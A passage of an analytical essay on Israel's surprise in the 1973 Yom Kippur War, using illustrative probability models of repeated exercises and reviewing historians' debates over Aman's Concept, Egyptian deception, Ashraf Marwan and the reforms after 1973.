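Egypt's exercises had ended without war every year since 1968, and Aman's analysts expected the one in October 1973 to end the same way. A careful statistician would also have lowered the odds of war after each quiet year. But the usual way of learning from past cases assumes that nobody is choosing them. If an opponent is choosing them, the same run of quiet years can be a reason for more alarm. The example below uses illustrative numbers to show how. Aman's analysts relied on experience and judgement, without formulas like those in the example.

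### Counting cases

Suppose an opponent masses troops near a border from time to time, and an estimator has to put a probability on war each time. At first the estimator has no idea how often such a concentration leads to war, and treats every rate from 0 to 100 per cent as equally likely. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing n harmless concentrations in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ, so each harmless case makes the low rates more believable. Averaging over all the rates from 0 to 1, with these weights, gives the chance that the next concentration means war:

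∫ p(1 − p)ⁿ dp ÷ ∫ (1 − p)ⁿ dp = 1/(n + 2)

Statisticians call this the rule of succession. It gives one half before any cases and 1/21, or 4.8 per cent, after 19 harmless ones.

Suppose that mobilising brings a loss of 1, whether or not war comes, and that being surprised brings a loss of 20. The average loss from staying at home is 20 times the chance of war, so mobilising is better only when that chance is above 1/20, or 5 per cent. After 18 harmless concentrations the chance is exactly 5 per cent. After 19 it is just below 5 per cent, so the army stays at home for the twentieth.

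The estimator was careful. The army mobilised for each of the first 18 concentrations, at a total cost of 18, nearly the cost of the surprise that mobilising was meant to prevent. One weakness of the formula is that it counts every concentration without a war as harmless, even if the opponent meant to attack and gave up when it saw the army mobilise. A deterred attack therefore lowers the estimate when it should raise it.

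The estimated chance of war also depends on what the estimator counts. *Strategic Surprise—Always?* (Gat, 2024) repeats Zeira's argument about two parrots. A red parrot predicts war every day and a blue one predicts peace, and after thousands of days the blue one has been right every time. Zeira asked which of them anyone would believe. By the rule of succession, the roughly 1,150 quiet days between the ceasefire of August 1970 and October 1973 put the chance of war on the next day at just under 0.1 per cent. Five quiet yearly exercises put the chance at the next exercise at 14 per cent, and Shazly's 22 call-ups of reservists would give about 4 per cent. Zeira's argument is a fair one against mobilising on an ordinary day. But the parrots' predictions ignore what is happening at the border, so the blue one's record is a poor guide to a day when an army is massing there.

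### When the opponent picks the date

Falk, Lipson and Konold (1994) analysed a different kind of waiting in *The Ups and Downs of the Hope Function In a Fruitless Search*. Someone is looking for a letter that has an 80 per cent chance of being in a desk, and is equally likely to be in any of its eight drawers. With each empty drawer, the chance that the letter is in the desk falls, but the chance that it is in the next drawer rises. They also describe a geneticist whose dean had said he might telephone between ten and eleven. By half past ten, the geneticist rightly thought the call less likely to come, but he was also right to be more nervous about putting each new bottle of flies to sleep, because the chance that a call would interrupt him had risen.

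The same reasoning applies to an opponent with a plan. Suppose there is an 80 per cent chance that it will attack at one of the next 20 concentrations, each equally likely. Of 100 such opponents, 80 will attack, four at each concentration, and 20 never will. The chance of war at the first concentration is therefore 4 in 100. By the end of the nineteenth, 76 have attacked. An estimator who has seen no attack must be facing one of the other 24, four of which will attack at the twentieth, so the chance is now 4 in 24, or 16.7 per cent. After i harmless concentrations, the chance of attack at the next one is 0.8/(20 − 0.8i).

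| Harmless concentrations so far | Chance of war at the next, by counting cases | Chance of war at the next, if the opponent may have a plan | Chance that such an opponent attacks at all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 4% | 80% |
| 5 | 14.3% | 5% | 75% |
| 10 | 8.3% | 6.7% | 66.7% |
| 15 | 5.9% | 10% | 50% |
| 19 | 4.8% | 16.7% | 16.7% |

The two methods disagree because they assume different things about where attacks come from. The counting rule assumes that every concentration has the same unknown chance of leading to an attack, so a harmless one only lowers the estimate of that chance. But an opponent with a plan has a limited number of dates, and each harmless concentration uses one up. The estimator has good reason to think the opponent is more peaceful than it first seemed, since the chance of any attack has dropped from 80 per cent to 16.7 per cent, but all of the remaining risk now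 falls on a single date.

With the same 5 per cent threshold, the two estimators act in nearly opposite ways. The one who counts cases mobilises for the first 18 concentrations but not for the twentieth, while the one who allows for a plan does not mobilise for the first five but does from the seventh onwards.

The rise to 16.7 per cent depends on there being a last possible date for the attack. If an opponent can wait indefinitely, a quiet year does not make an attack more likely. Sadat could not wait indefinitely, and Israelis could see that he was impatient, but they could not have said how many possible dates he had left.

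Spreading the chance of attack evenly over 20 dates also assumes that the attacker ignores what the defender does. An attacker who can see whether the army mobilises will wait until it does not. A determined attacker and a peaceful neighbour then both produce 19 harmless concentrations, so the record cannot distinguish them. The chance of an attack at the twentieth is still 80 per cent, while an estimator who counts cases puts it at 4.8 per cent. This is the extreme case because the attacker must know exactly when the defender will stop reacting, whereas Egypt had only the Israeli newspapers and what its lookouts saw across the canal.

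### What a sign is worth

The estimator also sees signs that an ordinary troop concentration may not include, such as bridges or an evacuation. To use a sign, it multiplies the odds of war by a likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the sign is if war is coming than if it is not. A 4.8 per cent chance is odds of 1 to 20.

If a sign is equally likely before an exercise and before a war, its likelihood ratio is 1 and it does not change the odds of war, however alarming it looks. If a sign is 50 times more likely before a war than before an exercise, it raises the odds from 1:20 to 50:20. That is a chance of about 71 per cent, far above the threshold, so the army mobilises.

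An estimator who began at 0.1 per cent, or odds of 1 to 999, and saw the same sign would move to odds of 50 to 999. That is a chance of about 4.8 per cent, still below the threshold, so the army stays at home. This estimator has handled the evidence correctly and raised the estimated chance of war almost fiftyfold. Reaching the threshold from 0.1 per cent takes a ratio of about 53, but from 4.8 per cent a ratio of 1.06 is enough.

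By the rule of succession, an estimator relying on harmless troop concentrations alone would need to see 998 of them to put the chance of attack as low as 0.1 per cent. Israel had seen far fewer exercises, so Zeira's "close to zero" must have come mainly from the Concept.

An estimator can also judge an attack unlikely because the plan looks foolish. Michael Handel, a scholar of strategy at the US Naval War College, called this the risk paradox, "the greater the risk, the less likely it seems". Military Strategy Magazine's *Michael Handel, October 7, and the Theory of Surprise* explains that the stronger side expects the attack to meet an alert defence and fail, so it does not prepare for it, which gives the attack a much better chance. The paradox describes Israeli thinking in 1973 well, but it is hard to use as a guide because most attacks that look hopeless never come, and it offers no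 way to pick out the few that will.

In *Surprise Attack*, a study of mid-twentieth-century cases, Betts argues that surprise attacks succeed because political leaders do not believe the warnings, not because intelligence services fail to give any. The 0.1 per cent estimator shows how someone can weigh a good warning and still not believe it. Israel fits his thesis only in part, though, since Zeira disbelieved the warnings more firmly than Meir did.

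Repetition also makes the signs less informative. If an army never takes bridges to a canal except to cross it, bridges at the canal are very strong evidence of war. After several years of exercises with bridges, they would be there whether or not war was coming, so their likelihood ratio falls towards 1. A run of exercises therefore lowers the analyst's starting estimate and weakens the evidence that could raise it.

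An attacker may get some of this effect without effort, because an army at the border usually has several peaceful explanations. Gat lists political pressure, gestures meant for the public at home, fear of being attacked, and exercises. American satellites could see Iraq's whole build-up before it invaded Kuwait in 1990, but the United States and Kuwait still thought Iraq was bluffing over a disputed oil field.

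Several moderate signs can provide as much evidence as one strong sign if the estimator combines them. If the chance of war starts at 0.1 per cent and three signs are each five times more likely before a war, an analyst who goes back to 0.1 per cent before judging each sign never gets above 0.5 per cent. Multiplying the three ratios gives 125, which raises the chance to about 11 per cent. The multiplication is valid only if the signs are independent. Guns and boats arrive together for any rehearsal of a crossing, so counting them separately would exaggerate the danger. The evacuation of the Soviet families had no such connection with an exercise.

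### The price of an alarm

The 5 per cent threshold is the loss from mobilising divided by the loss from being surprised. Two people who agree on the chance of war can therefore disagree about whether to mobilise, if they estimate those losses differently.

Israel's leaders seem to have underestimated the harm a surprise attack would do. *Surprise Attack* (Chorev, 1996), a study by an Israeli colonel, concludes that the leaders delayed further preparations largely because they were confident they could absorb an Arab attack "without excessive cost". In the example, if they set the loss from a surprise at 5 instead of 20, the threshold rises to 20 per cent, and four harmless concentrations are enough to keep the army at home.

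Ben-Zvi (1995), in *Perception, Misperception and Surprise in the Yom Kippur War*, goes further and makes this the main cause of the failure. He argues that Dayan did change his mind about Arab intentions in the last weeks. On 24 September the head of Northern Command reported an unprecedented concentration of Syrian armour, and two days later Dayan went to the Golan to look for himself. By then he thought a Syrian attack was a real and immediate possibility. In Ben-Zvi's view, however, the generals failed to revise their low opinion of what the Arab armies could do. If he is right, they were comparing the chance of war with the wrong threshold.

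The example allows only full mobilisation or nothing, but real commanders can take smaller steps. A precaution that costs 0.1 and prevents 5 of the 20 units of loss is worth taking if the probability of attack is above 2 per cent, so it is still worth taking after 19 harmless concentrations. Israel did something like this in early October when it sent the 7th Armoured Brigade to the Golan, against Aman's assessment, and raised the number of tanks there from 77 to 177. Gat credits the Golan's survival to that brigade and a reserve brigade that the army had moved to a camp nearer the front during the Blue-White alert. If he is right, the money spent on that false alarm helped save the Golan.

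Mobilising has drawbacks beyond lost wages. Gat writes that on 6 October Israeli tanks in Sinai did not move up to their forward positions in time because commanders feared that Egypt would mistake the move for an attack. False alarms also do political damage. Chorev writes that critics of the partial mobilisation that spring called it costly and unnecessary. He also cites the historian Uri Bar-Joseph, who believes that Zeira became more concerned with avoiding another Blue-White than with his main duty of giving warning. An officer who expects blame for a false alarm will wait for a higher probability of war before giving warning than the country's interests require.

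Psychologists call the loss of response after false alarms the cry-wolf effect, and Shlomo Breznitz wrote a book about it, *Cry Wolf* (1984). According to *False alerts in air traffic control conflict alerting system*, by Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009), people affected by it ignore true alerts and respond more slowly to all alerts. Wickens and colleagues note that research in health care and systems monitoring has tied the effect to the rate of false alarms. Some loss of response is reasonable, since a listener who trusts a source less after several wrong dates is applying the counting rule to the source. Laboratory work on alarm systems suggests a remedy, having found that people ignore far fewer alarms when they have another way to check whether each one is real.

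The wording of a warning also matters. *Cry Wolf or Equivocate?* reports an experiment in which people chose whether to risk a loss or pay to avoid it, the same choice an estimator faces. Flat advice was better at getting them to do nothing, but a stated probability was better at getting them to take precautions, because flat advice lost credibility once it had been wrong. Combining the two worked nearly as well as the better method in each case.

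Zeira took the opposite view, telling the Agranat Commission that he owed the chief of staff "the clearest and sharpest estimate possible". But Aman's phrase "low probability" could mean either 2 per cent or 10. In the example, where the threshold for mobilising is 5 per cent, the army should stay at home at 2 and mobilise at 10. Copple (2024), in *The Fallacy of Unambiguous Warning*, uses 1973 and Pearl Harbor to argue that planning around an unambiguous warning gives policymakers a false sense of security. With a threshold as low as 5 per cent, the army has to act long before the evidence is clear.

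### Building credit in order to spend it

The economist Sobel (1985) modelled someone who must decide whether to trust another person whose motives are unknown and who can be judged only by his actions. Even a dishonest person can benefit from being reliable at first, because accurate information or useful service earns credibility that he can exploit later. Honest and dishonest people may therefore look alike for a long time. Egypt's harmless exercises similarly made the announcement of another one believable.

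Sobel's models concern someone who gives help or information, whereas Israel knew that Egypt was an enemy. *Intelligence Breakthroughs* (Bils, Judd and Smith, 2024) comes closer to that situation. In its game, a target sends a message each round, and a spy may or may not be able to read it. The target can disguise its messages, but doing so lowers its payoff by an amount c. A spy who can read them gains by acting on what it learns, but gives itself away as soon as it acts, so it tends to hold back at first. Every quiet round makes the target less suspicious and more open, which gives the spy more to gain from acting.

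When the target's suspicion, measured as a probability, falls to c or below, it stops disguising its messages altogether, and a listening spy is then certain to strike. In the game, c is the equivalent of the 5 per cent threshold in the example. Below it, the target loses more by taking precautions than it gains from them. The target is sometimes caught even though it reasons correctly throughout, because it would lose more by guarding against everything.

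Their spy never becomes completely safe to ignore, either. If it never struck at some level of suspicion, the target would leave itself fully exposed at that level, and the spy would then gain by striking. Both sides avoid this by being unpredictable. A defender might copy them by mobilising for a few exercises picked at random, so that an attacker could not be sure of finding it unprepared on any given date. The defender would have to accept the expense of sometimes mobilising when it did not expect an attack.

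*How to Lie If You Must* (2025) tested a model of deception with data from an online experiment. It describes "strategic honesty", in which a sender builds trust with true signals and may exploit it later. Attempts to deceive easily damage that trust, so the sender cannot count on exploiting it often, but a country planning a surprise attack needs to do so only once.

An attacker's freedom to wait may also explain a pattern Gat describes. He lists 13 twentieth-century wars that began with an attempt at strategic surprise, from Japan's attack on Russia in 1904 to Iraq's invasion of Kuwait, and finds that every attempt succeeded. He considers the objection that attackers can postpone an attack when the other side looks ready, but still finds the unbroken record "mind-boggling". The objection seems stronger than he allows. If attackers strike only when the defender is not reacting, nearly all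 attacks will be surprises, even if alert defenders have prevented many others.

### What the attacker pays

In the example, the attacker's 19 rehearsals cost nothing. A real attacker has to move and feed troops and take reservists from their jobs each time. Egypt's army needed the practice anyway, but 19 exercises held only to deceive would be very expensive.

Each rehearsal may also provoke the defender into striking first, as Israel did in 1967. If the chance of that is only 2 per cent each time, the chance of it happening at least once in 19 rehearsals is about 32 per cent, so an attacker might well decide that five rehearsals are enough.

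The cover can also fail because someone reveals the plan. Before invading Ukraine in February 2022, Russia disguised its deployment as a large exercise. American intelligence still announced the invasion days ahead and gave a date, which Russia then put off by two days. Gat thinks such an exact forecast probably came from a source inside the Russian leadership. With such a source, an estimator doesn't have to work out whether an exercise is really preparation for war. According to Gat, the Ukrainian authorities still believed the deployment was a form of pressure, despite the warning.

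A defender who watches many exercises also learns what a normal one looks like. Suppose that none of the 19 harmless concentrations involved an evacuation of foreign families. By the same rule of succession, the chance of one at the next harmless concentration is 1/21. If evacuations precede half of all wars, the likelihood ratio is 10.5, and seeing one raises the chance of war from 4.8 per cent to about 34 per cent. The attacker could prevent this only by staging evacuations during its exercises too, and Egypt could hardly have asked the Soviet Union to fly its families home every autumn. For an estimator who started at 0.1 per cent, the same evacuation raises the chance of war to only about 1 per cent, which is too low to prompt mobilisation.

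## Was Israel deceived, or did it deceive itself?

Israel mostly deceived itself, though Egypt's secrecy helped the mistake last until the final night before the war. Aman entered October 1973 believing the probability of war was so low that even good evidence could barely raise it. That estimate came from the Concept, which Israeli analysts had built from genuine Egyptian documents and an accurate count of aircraft.

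Historians have argued about the rest for fifty years, partly because they are trying to explain different things. Some ask why Aman dismissed the warnings, and others ask why the army did so badly in the first three days, which even a perfect warning might not have prevented.

### The Commission and its critics

The Agranat Commission blamed Aman's rigid adherence to the Concept. Its best evidence is Aman's own paperwork, which shows that ninety minutes before the attack, analysts still doubted that Egypt had decided on war. Later research mostly supports this finding. INSS (2025) contrasts 1973 with Pearl Harbor, which Roberta Wohlstetter's 1962 book attributed to a lack of concrete warnings and a failure to separate real signals from noise. Studies of later surprises, including 1973, found that the victims had reliable warnings and misread them. Bar (2025) likewise concludes in *Intelligence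 and the Unknown Unknown* that Israel had ample intelligence of the attack but subordinated it to a preconception.

The most important reports Aman received in the last week before the war were true, and Aman explained them away. It also believed some false reports, such as the stories about broken Egyptian equipment, but fewer than we would expect if deception were the main reason Israel was surprised.

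The Commission has had critics from the start. Amir Oren, an Israeli defence columnist writing in the Jerusalem Strategic Tribune, points out that its terms of reference covered only the approach to war and the first three days of fighting. They left out Meir's diplomacy, including her secret contacts with Nixon's government. Israelis voted on 31 December 1973, three months before they could read the Commission's report. Some members admitted years later that they had thought it crucial to keep Meir's government stable. One of them, the former chief of staff Yigael Yadin, had asked her confidants just hours before he agreed to serve whether she would make him a minister.

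Zeira complained that the Commission had put all the blame on military officers. According to the Israeli heritage site Moreshet Gedolei HaUma, he also accused Meir of hiding her meeting with King Hussein from the inquiry. If he was right, the Commission praised Meir without knowing that Hussein had warned her in person.

These are good reasons to distrust the way the Commission divided the blame between generals and ministers. They weaken its finding about Aman much less, because historians can now read Aman's estimates. A better objection to that finding is that the word "obdurate" reflects hindsight. Zeira held the same belief in December 1972 and May 1973, and there was no war. The Commission hardly discussed how an analyst should test a theory or when to give it up.

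### Would any intelligence service have failed?

Michael Handel thought that almost any intelligence service might have been taken by surprise. In two studies of the war, published in 1976 and 1977, he described three kinds of noise that hide an attack. The first is the enemy's deliberate deception. The second comes from a long conflict, which produces threats and alarms that come to nothing. The third comes from the defender's own assumptions and office politics. An analyst in the middle of a crisis cannot tell how much of the confusion is due to deception. Handel concluded that surprise is close to inevitable.

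The American agencies' mistake supports Handel's argument, since they reached nearly the same wrong estimate as Aman. But Lieutenant Siman-Tov at Southern Command, the head of Aman's Syrian section, King Hussein's source in Syria, and the NSA all read the signs correctly at the time. Handel could answer that somebody predicts war in every crisis, and that people remember the ones who happened to be right. That would be enough to explain away one lieutenant's warning, but it is less convincing against four sources that had little contact with each other.

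In *Failures in National Intelligence Estimates*, Shlaim (1976) gave more weight to institutions. The article begins with a distinction between surprise in method, place and time, drawn by Haim Bar-Lev, Elazar's predecessor as chief of staff. Bar-Lev thought the Arabs had achieved only surprise in time. Shlaim found it arguable that they had achieved all three. If they had, an earlier warning would have dealt only with the timing.

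Aman's monopoly on intelligence estimates may have contributed to the mistake, but it cannot have been necessary, because Washington had several agencies that were free to disagree and they failed too. Those agencies were less independent on this subject than they looked, however, because they deferred to Israel about its own safety.

### Zeira, Bandman and the need for an answer

The historian Uri Bar-Joseph and the psychologist Arie Kruglanski offered a more personal explanation in a 2003 article. Kruglanski had developed the idea of a need for cognitive closure, a desire for a definite answer, almost any answer, rather than uncertainty. People with a strong need for closure seize on an early answer and then freeze, so they stop taking in later information.

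Bar-Joseph and Kruglanski found this trait in Zeira and in Lieutenant-Colonel Yona Bandman, who ran Aman's Egyptian branch. Zeira had no patience for long, open discussions and humiliated officers who came to meetings unprepared. He reportedly said that those who had predicted war in the spring of 1973 should not expect promotion. Bandman resisted changes to anything he had written. *Sudden Attack*, an INSS review of a book by Bar-Joseph, reports his later argument that failures of warning often begin with conscious acts by intelligence chiefs. Zeira's misleading answer to Elazar about the telephone taps is such an act.

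Nobody measured either man's need for closure in 1973. The two scholars inferred it from behaviour they already knew had ended badly, and people praise the same habits in a decisive officer who turns out to be right. Zeira's character also cannot explain the Concept, which Aman held before he arrived, or why the Americans made the same error.

It does help explain the last morning. Meir, Elazar and Zeira all received Marwan's message within about an hour. Meir and Elazar accepted that war was coming, while Zeira still argued against it. They had the same evidence, so the difference must come from Zeira himself or from his position. His position is a serious rival explanation, because he had staked his career on the estimate and they had not.

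ISSF's *Roundtable 10-15*, in which scholars discuss a later book by Bar-Joseph and the political scientist Rose McDermott, adds narcissism to the traits worth examining in a leader. The reviewers share Bar-Joseph and McDermott's doubt that reorganising an intelligence service will end its failures.

INSS's *Israel's Intelligence Assessment before the Yom Kippur War* (2010) is unusual because its author, Zeira's head of research Aryeh Shalev, was responsible for the estimate and explains where it went wrong. He also asks which assessments an intelligence branch can make with great certainty and which it should not be asked to make. Like Zeira, he partly blames the collection services for failing to supply the most important information.

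He is right to ask what intelligence can know, since Aman could count guns with confidence but could only guess at Sadat's decision. The question is less convincing as a defence, because Aman's director had promised to warn of the enemy's intention. Its research branch also gave war a low probability, when it could have said that both armies were ready and that it did not know what Sadat had decided. The complaint about the collectors is weaker still, because they had supplied photographs of the bridging equipment and the news of the Soviet evacuation.

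### Mistakes that a better estimate would not have fixed

Oren thinks the Commission focused on the wrong assumption. He says Dayan and Elazar, and later Meir, stopped relying on Aman's "low probability" about 36 hours before the attack. They did not know that war was coming, but they worked on the assumption that it might be, and still left the reserves at home. Their motto was "The regulars will block". Oren sees this as the real Concept, a political belief that the standing army could repel a joint attack in any circumstances, and that Israel was therefore in no hurry to offer concessions. The United States shared some of this political outlook and, according to The Cairo Review's *Israel and the United States Did Not See the 1973 War Coming*, supported Israel's policy of preserving the situation that the 1967 war had created.

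On Saturday morning, Meir approved a large call-up within hours of hearing from Zamir. If confidence in the regulars had decided the matter, certain news of war should not have changed anything, so the estimate did matter, at least for her. Oren's explanation fits Dayan better. VINnews' *Zvi Zamir, Mossad Chief Who Warned of Impending Yom Kippur War, Dies* (2024) repeats Bar-Joseph's report that Dayan objected to calling up the whole system "just because of a few messages from Zvika" (Zamir). Dayan believed the warning enough to want some reserves, but only a few because he trusted the regulars.

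In *The Yom Kippur War* (2020), Gershon Hacohen, a retired major-general at Israel's Begin-Sadat Center for Strategic Studies, doubts that a few more days' warning would have prevented the setbacks of the first days in Sinai. He argues that senior commanders found the intelligence failure convenient because it drew attention away from their own poor preparation. In his view, they were as guilty as the intelligence officers of missing the change in Egypt's strategy. He cites Jackie Even, deputy commander of a division in Sinai, whose account of the failed counter-attacks of 8 and 9 October suggests that a fully deployed army might have done no better, and perhaps worse. But the reserves in those attacks had rushed to the front after a surprise, so the attacks don't clearly show how much a warning would have helped.

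Hacohen also disputes the historian Yoav Gelber's claim that Israel had unknowingly lost its power to deter. He replies that Sadat knew Israel's strength well and for that reason planned a war small enough for Egypt to withstand it. That seems right, and it helps explain Aman's mistake. Aman agreed with the Egyptian high command about the Israeli air force but misjudged what Egypt could do in spite of it.

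Rezk, drawing on British and American files, argues that the main failure was in judging Egypt's ability to fight. British and American analysts understood that Sadat would probably fight if diplomacy failed and that a limited victory would serve his purpose, but they did not believe his army could achieve one. She traces this doubt to ideas about Arab culture and to the departure of the Soviet advisers. Israel's confidence also spread to British and American officials. A general in British defence intelligence rejected a young colonel's forecast of an Egyptian attack because the Israelis insisted that their canal defences were impregnable. Ray Cline, who ran the State Department's intelligence bureau, said after the war that "we were brainwashed by the Israelis who brainwashed themselves".

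Rezk sets her finding against a formula that Shlaim used: perceived threat equals the estimate of the enemy's capability multiplied by the estimate of its intent. If either estimate is close to zero, the perceived threat is small. Shlaim thought that Israel's view of Arab intent had led it to overlook the visible growth in Arab capability. Rezk thinks that London and Washington judged intent roughly correctly but misjudged capability.

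Both can be correct because they describe different governments. In Israel's case, the estimates of intent and capability are hard to separate because Aman inferred what Sadat wanted from what his air force could do, so it did not have two independent numbers to multiply.

### How much credit does the Egyptian plan deserve?

Egyptian writers usually credit a master plan. According to Mansour, the designers of Operation Badr built deception into it at the strategic, operational and tactical levels, and wanted to convince Israelis that the Arabs had no inclination to fight. On this account, Egypt helped to produce the Concept as well as exploiting it.

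In a 2006 article, the Israeli intelligence historian Yigal Sheffy argued that Egypt's deception had a narrower aim, which was to keep Israel from striking first and from reinforcing the front before the crossing. This could work even if nobody in Tel Aviv believed in peace, as long as Israel reacted too late. Marwan's message on the last night supports Sheffy's argument. Marwan said the Egyptians were surprised at how little Israel had done, and they would have had less reason for surprise if they had expected to convince Aman completely.

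Sheffy also stressed how little Egyptian evidence is available. Most of what historians know about the deception plan comes from memoirs written after it succeeded, by people who benefited from that success. Egypt has published more since then. ECSS's *הזירה הימית במלחמת אוקטובר* (2024) is a Hebrew translation of one chapter of a three-volume Egyptian encyclopedia of the war, which runs to more than 1,000 pages and includes contributions from senior officers and academics. But a retrospective work by one side cannot replace the original orders. Without more of those orders, nobody can say how many of the measures in the Egyptian accounts were part of a plan in 1973 and how many were attributed to it afterwards.

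Egypt did not invent several of the things that misled Aman most, such as the conditions in the Concept and Syria's lost air battle. The plan's clearest success was secrecy. Egypt kept the date from nine in ten of the officers Israel later captured, so until the last night Israel had plenty of evidence of preparations but very little evidence of a decision to attack.

### Was Marwan a double agent?

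If Ashraf Marwan was working for Egypt, deception explains much more of Israel's surprise. Zeira argued that he was, in his memoirs and for the rest of his life, and Ahron Bregman, the London historian who exposed Marwan's identity in 2002, agrees. In The Jewish Chronicle's *Double talk in the Yom Kippur War*, Bregman calls Marwan "the jewel in the crown of the Egyptian deception plan", though he regrets having named him. The two had arranged to meet on the day in June 2007 when Marwan fell to his death from his London balcony, and an inquest could not decide between suicide and murder.

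The quarrel had by then reached the courts. Zamir accused Zeira of leaking Marwan's name, and Zeira sued him for libel. The dispute went to arbitration, and *The intelligence chief who went fishing in the cold* reports that in March 2007 the arbitrator ruled that Zeira had leaked the name to unauthorised journalists. The ruling did not settle whom Marwan had worked for.

Both sides accept most of the facts about his conduct and read them differently.

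| What Marwan did | If he worked for Egypt | If he worked for Israel |
|---|---|---|
| Handed over the order of battle and the crossing plans | He was buying trust | He was selling secrets |
| Named several dates for war from mid-1972, without documents | He was wearing out Israel's patience | Sadat kept changing his mind |
| Said in mid-September that war would come at the end of 1973 | He was hiding the real date | Egypt and Syria had not yet fixed it |
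| Sent no further word of war until 4 October | He waited until a warning could do little good | He learned late, or was afraid to make contact |
| Warned on 5 October of an attack "towards evening" the next day | He protected his reputation and cost Israel four hours | He told what he knew, with the hour from an older plan |

The former Aman researcher writing for ICGS adds that Marwan never took a polygraph test and refused a device that would have let the Mossad contact him. On 19 October, when Israeli tanks were west of the canal, Marwan incorrectly reported that 400 Scuds were aimed at Tel Aviv. ICGS credits this report with helping to bring about the ceasefire, but the United States and the Soviet Union were pressing for one anyway, so the report may not have made much difference.

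In September 2025 the journalist Ronen Bergman (a different man from Bregman) took Egypt's side in the newspaper Yedioth Ahronoth, citing unpublished intelligence files. Ynet's *Egypt praises 1973 Yom Kippur war spy after Israeli report* reports Bergman's claim that from late August Marwan sat in the meetings where Sadat and Assad planned the war and chose 6 October, and then gave Israel other dates. Bergman also quoted Shlomo Gazit, who had rebuilt Aman after the war. In remarks released after his death, Gazit called Marwan "the central cog in Egypt's deception plan". The Mossad called the findings "baseless".

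Egypt Today's *Israeli media says Ashraf Marwan was ‘spearhead of Egyptian deception’* (2025) presented the investigation as a sign that Israel was coming round to the Egyptian version. It was one newspaper's conclusion, and the charge about the date has a weakness. Sadat and Assad gave the order for 6 October only on 22 September, so a mid-September report that gave the end of the year as the date could have been an honest account of an unsettled plan, though Marwan's silence after 22 September is harder to excuse.

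Bar-Joseph made the fullest case that Marwan was not a double agent, and in *A Question of Loyalty* he calls him the best source the Mossad had ever had. A reviewer in CIA's *The Angel* found his book on the subject convincing. The strongest evidence in Marwan's favour is the warning itself. Because of it, Elazar proposed an air strike for that day and Israel began to mobilise some five hours before the attack. Meir turned down the strike, but Egypt could not have counted on that. According to Brookings' *How Israel ignored its most valuable spy*, the warning probably saved the Golan. If Marwan was a double agent and Sheffy is right about the purpose of the deception, Egypt used its best agent to invite the two responses it most wanted to prevent. It could have protected his reputation at far less risk to its attack by having him telephone the warning at noon on Saturday.

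ICGS answers that Egypt deliberately gave Marwan more credibility than he needed. This argument is flawed because it treats any help he gave Israel as evidence that he was betraying it, so no report of his could ever count in his favour. ICGS also raises the possibility that Egyptian intelligence sometimes used him without his knowledge. He could then have been loyal to Israel and still passed on a false date that somebody had fed him. Nothing published so far rules this out.

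Most of the witnesses have something to protect. Zeira's theory moved the blame from Aman to the Mossad, and the Mossad's defence of Marwan protects its most famous operation. Asharq Al-Awsat's *Ashraf Marwan... The Man of a Single Story* covers a Mossad book that rejects the claim that Marwan was a double agent. The same newspaper quotes Nasr Salem, a former head of Egyptian army reconnaissance, who says that Marwan helped to carry out the deception and drew the head of the Mossad away from Tel Aviv hours before the war. It presents this as the general's opinion and cites no document from 1973. Mohammed Rashad, who headed the Israeli department of Egyptian military intelligence from 1966 to 1978, had less to gain from his account. He said in a 2022 interview that Marwan was not a double agent and had spied for Israel mainly for money, although an Egyptian officer would have had every reason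 to claim such a triumph if it had been real.

Zeira's position was also inconsistent. According to The Jewish Chronicle's *Obituary*, he already thought in the spring of 1973 that Marwan was planting disinformation. He should then have re-examined the Concept, which owed so much to Marwan's documents, but he kept it while distrusting Marwan's warnings.

Zamir died in January 2024 and Zeira on 21 November 2025, at the age of 97, as Ynet's *Eli Zeira, IDF intelligence chief widely blamed for Yom Kippur War failure* reports. Whether Egypt was directing Marwan remains unsettled. A prewar Egyptian file showing that somebody was giving him instructions would settle it, but none has appeared. On the present evidence, Marwan was probably a genuine spy for Israel, though he may have held back or misunderstood some of what he knew.

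Even if the opposite answer were correct, Aman would still be responsible for much of the failure. ICGS supposes that Aman would have given an adequate warning if not for Marwan, but concedes that independent signs pointed quite clearly to the attack, and Aman had explained those away too.

### Take away the deception, or take away the Concept

If Aman had held the Concept but Egypt had made no effort to deceive it, the yearly exercises would still have taken place, because they began as training, and the same five divisions would have stood on the canal. Aman would not have seen the stories about Sadat's health, the pilgrimage notices or the men fishing on the bank. These probably made little difference to analysts who could look at crossing equipment beside the water and still rate war a low probability.

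Losing the secrecy would have hurt Egypt far more. If thousands of officers had known the date for a week, their radio traffic or a captured patrol could have given Israel evidence of an actual order to attack. Zeira might have explained that away too, but Meir and Elazar probably would not have, since one specific message was enough to convince them on 6 October. Egypt's secrecy may therefore have denied Israel a few days of mobilisation, which would have mattered a great deal on the Golan.

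Egypt's deception might have worked even against analysts who thought a small war possible. They would still have seen a familiar exercise and would not have known the date. In December 1972 Zamir had predicted a small war, but according to ICGS he told the General Staff on 24 September 1973 that the Mossad did not expect war soon. Analysts in Washington were also wrong, even though they understood why Sadat might fight.

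But those analysts would have started from a much higher estimate. In the illustrative calculation for harmless troop concentrations, five quiet exercises leave a 14 per cent chance of war at the next one. If an evacuation of foreign families precedes half of all wars, and none accompanied those five exercises, seeing one raises the chance to about 37 per cent. These figures don't measure the actual risk in 1973, but even a 14 per cent chance would justify some precautions. The evacuation would have been a reason to call up reserves on Friday morning, about a day earlier than Israel did.

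Sadat might then have called off the attack. Oren argues that Sadat could have done so with little to lose, mocked the Israelis as prone to panic, and waited for another chance. Israel would have paid for a second false alarm in one year, and Zeira would have looked right again. Even so, removing the Concept would have changed more than removing the planted stories, and probably more than removing the secrecy, because Israel could then have acted on evidence it already had.

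It would not have corrected the army's tactics, so if Sadat had attacked anyway, the first days on the canal would probably still have gone badly.

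## Did the reforms after 1973 prevent a repeat?

The reforms did not prevent a repeat. On 7 October 2023, fifty years and a day after the attack of 1973, Hamas, the Palestinian Islamist movement that ruled the Gaza Strip, broke through Israel's border fence. The attackers killed about 1,200 people and took 251 hostages. Israel had carried out only some of the reforms the Agranat Commission recommended. In 2023, officers warned of an attack, some through channels Israel had created after 1973, but their superiors still believed Hamas did not want a war.

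### What Israel changed

The Commission wanted to end Aman's monopoly on estimates. *Who Should Provide Israel with Strategic Warning?* (Roll, 2025), a Hoover Institution policy brief, lists its four proposals. The prime minister would have an intelligence adviser from outside the army. The Foreign Ministry's research unit would take over political analysis, the Mossad would get its own analysts, and Aman would keep to military matters. The cabinet could then compare Aman's estimate with at least one other before relying on it.

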